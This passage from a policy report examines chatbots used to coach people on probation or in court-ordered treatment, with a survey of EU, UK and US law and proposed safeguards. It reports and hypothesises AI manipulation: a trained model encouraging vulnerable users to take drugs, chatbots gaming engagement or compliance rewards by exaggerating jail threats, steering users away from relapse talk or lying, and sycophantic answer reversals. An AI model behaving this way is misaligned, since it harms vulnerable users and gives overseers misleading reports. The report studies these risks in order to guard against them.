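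Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do but not how often it happens. The model is also very old by current standards. But later evidence suggests that real users reward flattery. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the overly flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) cites an experiment in which people preferred and trusted flattering chatbots. Those chatbots also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, which would be a bad effect on someone in a course on domestic violence.

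### What would a reward for "compliance" teach?

It isn't known whether any supervision vendor trains a chatbot to maximize engagement or compliance. But both would be natural to measure, and we can work out roughly what a reward based on either would favor.

If a chatbot is trained to maximize the number of messages a client sends, helping him recover could lower its score, because someone who recovers and gets a job will probably write less. Training would favor replies that kept him writing, which could include ones that left his worries unresolved or made him feel guilty about saying goodbye.

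Whether a reward for compliance is safer depends on what the system records. If it records attendance, training might favor exaggerated warnings about jail, especially for the clients who are most afraid of it. If it records the client's own reports of staying off drugs, the chatbot could improve its score by steering conversations away from relapse. The officer would then see better results while the client's drug use stayed the same. As with the false booking, the reward depends on a report instead of on what happened.

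Verified drug tests would be harder to game, but a chatbot could still earn the reward by lying to people to keep them off drugs. The vendor would also have to penalize dishonest methods and check for them among the most vulnerable clients. The vendor could ask people what they think of the chatbot months later, preferably after their supervision has ended. Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot in the long run, and people still on probation have an extra reason to rate it highly.

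### How developers treat manipulation

In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for identifying dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. It released results from these experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. The same year, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behavior. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta and Anthropic have also addressed manipulation or persuasion in public documents.

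These frameworks are mainly for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and Google's addresses severe, large-scale harm. A chatbot that frightens 20 people on probation into sharing their location would fall far below that threshold. A developer also can't test every system prompt its customers will write. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where people will use them, and list mental health and companionship among the settings that still need study.

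### Would the effects be larger under supervision?

None of these studies reports recruiting people because they were on probation, in court-ordered treatment or detained in a hospital. If Google DeepMind's 3,749 American participants were typical adults, about 50 of them would have been on probation or parole, but the study doesn't report their results separately.

The participants were mostly paid volunteers who could quit. Payment bought attention that a chatbot wouldn't normally get, so the results overstate the effect in everyday use. An institution can demand that attention, so the overstatement may be smaller under supervision. People who can't leave may also hear the same message many more times. But they have good reason to distrust a chatbot that belongs to the probation department, and distrust would make it less persuasive. They might also say they agree when they don't, so a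 study that relied on their answers would overstate the effect.

Most of the conversations were short. Months of contact could build trust and reliance that a 14-minute chat can't. If so, the experiments understate a companion's influence. But people also get bored, and in the eight-week experiment, participants with more opportunities to be persuaded weren't persuaded more than the rest.

The low stakes of the experiments probably matter most, and their effect depends on what the chatbot asks for. Few people have strong feelings about an invented supplement, while someone with an addiction may have tried to stop many times. The experiments therefore probably overstate how easily a chatbot could change drug use. They may understate how easily it could get a frightened person to make a small concession, such as agreeing to share their journal with their supervising officer, because nobody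 in the experiments risked jail by saying no.

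## What do laws and professional standards allow?

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious law to apply to a chatbot that frightens people on probation into sharing their journals, because it bans some forms of manipulation by AI. The ban applies only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so many manipulative chatbots probably fall outside it. Most other laws on chatbots protect consumers or patients, and it is often unclear whether they apply to a tool that a probation department runs.

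### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the Act contains two bans on harmful influence. The first covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same harm requirement but does not require proof that the person's ability to decide was impaired. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

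Suppose a chatbot falsely hints to a man that his officer suspects him, so he takes a drug test he might otherwise have skipped. Taking the test probably keeps him out of jail, so significant harm is hard to show and the lie is probably legal under Article 5. The ban might apply if the same lie got him to hand over a journal that led to his imprisonment.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. The list does not include loss of liberty, though prison can cause all four. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the vendor could not reasonably foresee or control, so a vendor might argue that the court caused the harm. That argument would be weak for a product built to pass information to probation officers.

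The Commission also describes a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, but makes no hidden attempt to influence their decisions beyond promoting healthy habits. It considers this chatbot outside the bans because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, an addiction program could influence people in ways they can't notice, as long as it only promoted recovery. This will seem too permissive to anyone who thinks people are entitled to honest influence whatever the result. However, a chatbot that also coaxed out admissions for a probation officer would not fit the Commission's example.

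The European Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, for example by gaming human feedback, even if nobody intended the manipulation. This could cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs, if its maker had not taken reasonable steps to prevent such behavior.

Many psychiatric patients would count as having a disability, because the term includes long-term mental impairments. It is less clear whether being on probation is a "specific social or economic situation." The Commission interprets this phrase to mean a legal status or membership in a vulnerable social or economic group, and says that debt, temporary unemployment or migration status may qualify. Probation is also a legal status, so it could reasonably qualify, but the Commission doesn't mention it and wants regulators to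 interpret the bans narrowly. Loneliness alone does not qualify, although exploiting it could still break the ban on manipulation.

### The exception for treatment

Under recital 29 of the Act, neither ban affects medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental illness, that follows the applicable law and medical standards. A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding itself. The recital gives explicit consent by the patient or a legal representative as an example of these standards. The European Commission's own example is stricter, because it makes consent a condition for using subliminal techniques in therapy.

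This difference matters for anyone a court has ordered into treatment. Suppose a man must attend an addiction clinic or go to jail, and he signs a form accepting the clinic's chatbot. His consent is explicit, but it may not be free, and the Commission expects a free choice when it distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. If consent has to be free, the exception probably doesn't cover his treatment. If it only has to be explicit, the clinic can rely on his signature even though he signed under threat of jail.

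Some countries let clinicians treat patients in compulsory psychiatric care who refuse to consent. Such treatment could fit the recital's wording, because it is lawful and the recital mentions consent only as an example, but it would fail the Commission's stricter condition. If a patient lacks capacity, a legal representative may be able to consent even if the patient objects.

The exception also covers only medical treatment, so a hospital could try to rely on it, but a probation department whose app contains the same exercises probably could not. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. A clinic needs the exception only if its chatbot would otherwise break the bans, and it can avoid breaking them by using honest methods.

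### Which tools are high-risk, and when the rules start

The Act allows high-risk systems but requires the companies that make them and the organizations that use them to manage risks and keep people in control. Public bodies usually also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, includes law enforcement tools that assess someone's risk of reoffending. The Act counts authorities that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement, so a probation service should normally qualify.

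An app that analyzes a client's behavior to warn an officer of "emerging risks" could therefore be high-risk if it estimates the client's chance of reoffending. A chatbot that only sends reminders and teaches coping skills probably isn't. Software that infers emotions from a voice or face is also high-risk. But the Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, so software that infers them from typed messages falls outside this category.

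Human involvement doesn't change how an AI system is classified under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This applies even to software that, as vendors often stress, supports officers rather than replacing them.

A treatment chatbot can also be high-risk under the EU's AI Act if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act's duties then apply in addition to the ordinary device rules (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

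None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July after technical standards and national oversight bodies fell behind schedule. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a European probation service can use software that predicts reoffending without meeting these duties, though data protection law still applies. The Act already bans predicting crime solely from someone's profile or personality.

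The Act's transparency rules started on August 2, 2026, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes. The rules generally require chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are talking to AI, but they do not require anyone to tell a man on probation that his officer can read the conversation.

Companies that break the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether and how much regulators can fine its public authorities, so a probation service might face no fine. Anyone affected can complain to the national regulator, which may help people under supervision who can't afford a lawyer.

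### The Council of Europe and the United Kingdom

In October 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on the use of AI in prisons and probation, CM/Rec(2024)5. Under this recommendation, AI should assist staff without replacing them or their contact with the people they supervise. Services should use it only where necessary and proportionate, and people should be able to have a human review decisions that affect their rights. The recommendation also addresses the companies that supply the technology.

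These principles would apply even to a coaching chatbot that the AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk. They would be grounds for objecting if a department used one to cut most of its officers' appointments with people on probation. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a person on probation can cite it to support an argument but can't sue over it alone.

The United Kingdom belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU. It has no general AI law, but other laws apply. Under the Human Rights Act, a probation service must justify interfering with someone's private life, which would include reading their conversations about cravings. Data protection law limits what information the service may collect and how it may use it. Central government departments must also publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public.

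British law gives people extra protection from significant decisions that involve no meaningful human input. They can generally ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result, with some exceptions in law enforcement. This protection does not cover an alert that an officer properly investigates. But if the officer approves 30 alerts in ten minutes, a lawyer could argue that the human involvement was not meaningful.

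In Britain, a mental health chatbot's intended purpose and how it works determine whether it is a medical device, so a treatment tool may need approval that a reminder app doesn't. NHS England's guidance on bedroom cameras is the closest official guidance for psychiatric wards. There is no equivalent guidance for chatbots in probation. The Government Office for Science roundtable advised deciding what a policy should achieve before asking whether technology can help, but its notes are not government policy.

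### American rules on therapy and companion chatbots

In August 2025, Illinois became the first state to explicitly regulate AI in psychotherapy, according to Szoke (2025). Its law bars AI from providing therapy but lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting tasks. Mathematica's *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* summarizes similar steps in other states. These laws treat a chatbot as either a therapist or a consumer product, and a supervision app may be neither.

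| Rule | Main requirement | Would it reach a probation department's chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | Possibly, if the chatbot treats addiction or mental illness |
| Nevada | AI may not deliver therapy or counseling | Possibly, if the exercises count as counseling |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | Possibly, if users would reasonably think it offers therapy |
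| California, Senate Bill 243 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they aren't human and have a plan for suicidal users | Possibly, if it builds an ongoing relationship |
| California, Assembly Bill 489 | AI may not pose as a licensed health professional | Only if the chatbot does this |
| FDA device rules | Software intended to treat a condition may need authorization | Only if its intended use is treatment |

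None of these rules specifically forbids a judge from making the use of a chatbot a condition of probation. They also mainly regulate companies and licensed professionals, so a public agency might argue that they don't apply to it, even if they apply to its vendor.

Utah's law may protect confidentiality best. It generally prohibits the supplier of a mental health chatbot from selling or sharing what users type, but it covers only generative chatbots that resemble therapy. If it covered a probation app, the vendor might break the law by forwarding messages to an officer, though the department could argue that it operates the app itself and so is not an outside party.

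The Illinois law requires written, specific and revocable consent when AI processes data from a therapy session. That would help protect someone in court-ordered treatment, as long as the clinic didn't report the withdrawal of consent as noncompliance. Szoke identifies ambiguities in the law, and one open question is how it treats software that flags patients at risk.

Whether the FDA regulates a treatment chatbot depends largely on what the vendor says it is for. The agency regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disease, but usually not software that only promotes general wellness. When FDA advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorized any. In *Remain cautious when using chatbots to provide mental healthcare*, the psychiatrist John Torous also says that no therapy chatbot has FDA approval, and warns that companies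 could face penalties for unsupported claims. A vendor can avoid much of this regulation by selling relapse-prevention exercises as "accountability," even if they closely resemble treatment.

Like the federal addiction-record rules, professional standards often don't apply to a probation department's own app. Under guidance on the website of the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, therapists should explain an AI tool's benefits, risks and data practices, obtain informed consent, and keep learning what the tool can and can't do. A probation officer without a therapist's license has no such duty when giving a client an app.

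Treatment courts could adopt these standards themselves. In MacKenzie (2025), in *AI in Treatment Courts*

, a retired judge urges them to set clear boundaries now, partly because participants are already turning to chatbots as a substitute for therapy.

### Standards for the justice system

The Center for Justice Innovation wrote its October 2026 brief for the agencies that buy these tools, the vendors that build them and the clinicians who already do this work. It says the person using the chatbot should know who else is listening and be able to question what the chatbot tells them. The Center considers this more important than whether a machine can understand someone as well as a person can.

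If a chatbot tells a man under supervision that he may leave the county for a funeral, he needs a written rule or a person to check with, since he could go to jail if the chatbot is wrong. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" isn't enough, because a sycophantic model may change a correct answer when the user doubts it, or repeat a wrong one with more confidence.

A common proposal would require human oversight of every AI system in a high-stakes setting. Adler calls this necessary but insufficient in the June 2026 brief *Sympathy for the Robots*. People often turn to AI because they can't get human help, so a uniform requirement could make chatbots too expensive to offer where care is scarcest. Reviewers may also miss the kinds of mistakes they make themselves, such as treating someone's reaction to losing their home as a symptom of illness.

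The time needed for review depends on how much the reviewers read. In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply, and users sent an average of 260 messages each. If each message got one reply and each reply took 30 seconds to check, review would take a little over two hours per user. At that rate, an officer with 50 clients would spend about 13 hours a week checking replies over the trial's eight weeks. A clinic in a poor rural county could hardly spare that much staff time, but it might be able to review a sample and respond to emergencies.

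The same brief describes other safeguards for emotionally responsive AI: regular reminders that it isn't human, referral to professional help in a crisis, firm limits on risky conversations and routine audits by clinicians. Adler also wants tools for people in the justice system to include early questions about housing, food, benefits and separation from family. These questions could prevent a common waste of effort, such as giving breathing exercises to a man who is sleeping in his car and probably needs housing more.

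In an earlier brief, *A Line in the Sand*, Adler, Antoine and Varshney go further and call for a moratorium on any AI in the criminal justice system that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. Before using AI for anything else, agencies would have to test it on realistic cases. They would start with the lowest-risk settings and avoid jails and prisons where possible.

This moratorium could allow a coaching chatbot if nothing a person told it could lead to a sanction, but it would prohibit an app that reports relapses to an officer. Adler and colleagues also suggest that predictive software could identify clients who need urgent help. If an officer receives such a prediction, however, it could affect the client's liberty just as a relapse alert could, so the moratorium would need a clear rule about who sees it.

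In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, health informatics experts Grando and Solomonides (2026) worry that a patient's care team may not know what a chatbot has recorded or replied over several weeks. They recommend enforceable safety standards, clinical testing, monitoring after release and clearer liability. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies to people who provide care, and a therapist can have access to these records without giving it to someone who can recommend jail.

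### What the safeguards would prevent and cost

Five safeguards would address most of the problems with coaching people under supervision.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep coaching records away from staff who impose sanctions | Officers using confessions as evidence | Officers miss some chances to help |
| Offer a real alternative without a penalty | The chatbot becoming another condition to break | Staff time for those who choose it |
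| Disclose the chatbot's goals | Hidden attempts to serve the institution | Little money, but perhaps some influence |
| Commission independent audits | Harmful behavior that the vendor missed or ignored | Fees, and some loss of privacy |
| Let people challenge alerts | Penalties based on false alarms | Staff time to investigate |

Keeping companion conversations separate from supervision records probably matters most. The vendor could delete conversations after a short time, or a legislature could bar their use in violation hearings. A privacy setting is not enough, because an agency or a court could have it changed. Agencies may resist separation because governments and technology providers consider data sharing essential to connecting their systems, according to the Government Office for Science.

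A real alternative to the chatbot has to be something people would reasonably choose, such as a session with a counselor at a convenient time. The department could offer this and still save money. The computer sessions in the MAPIT trial cost 60% as much as sessions with a person. At that ratio, if 30% of clients chose a counselor, the department would pay 72% of what it would cost to have a counselor see everyone. The alternative would also help the department learn whether the chatbot is any good, because people could leave it without risking jail.

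Disclosing the goals is the easiest safeguard. The first screen could state that the chatbot encourages people to attend appointments and stop using drugs, and list exactly what it reports. If a vendor considers its system prompt a trade secret, or worries that publishing it would help people get around the safety rules, it could show the exact wording only to an auditor.

An audit has to look for harm to small groups. If a chatbot behaves badly only with the most vulnerable 2% of clients, an auditor would need to read the conversations of about 150 randomly chosen clients to have a 95% chance of including even one from that group. This would also expose the records that the first safeguard protects. Auditors could avoid much of this work and exposure by posing as clients, including lonely or frightened ones, and could repeat the tests after each major update. They should not depend on the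 vendor for future work, or they may be reluctant to report bad results.

A right to challenge alerts is useful only if the person learns about the alert before it affects them. The hypothetical detector described earlier would produce 95 false alerts a week in a department with 1,000 clients. If each one led to a 15-minute challenge, staff would spend about 24 hours a week on them. The department could reduce this work by deleting alerts that nobody confirms and requiring independent evidence before any penalty. The man who works nights could then show his schedule once, and the department could correct the setting that keeps flagging him.
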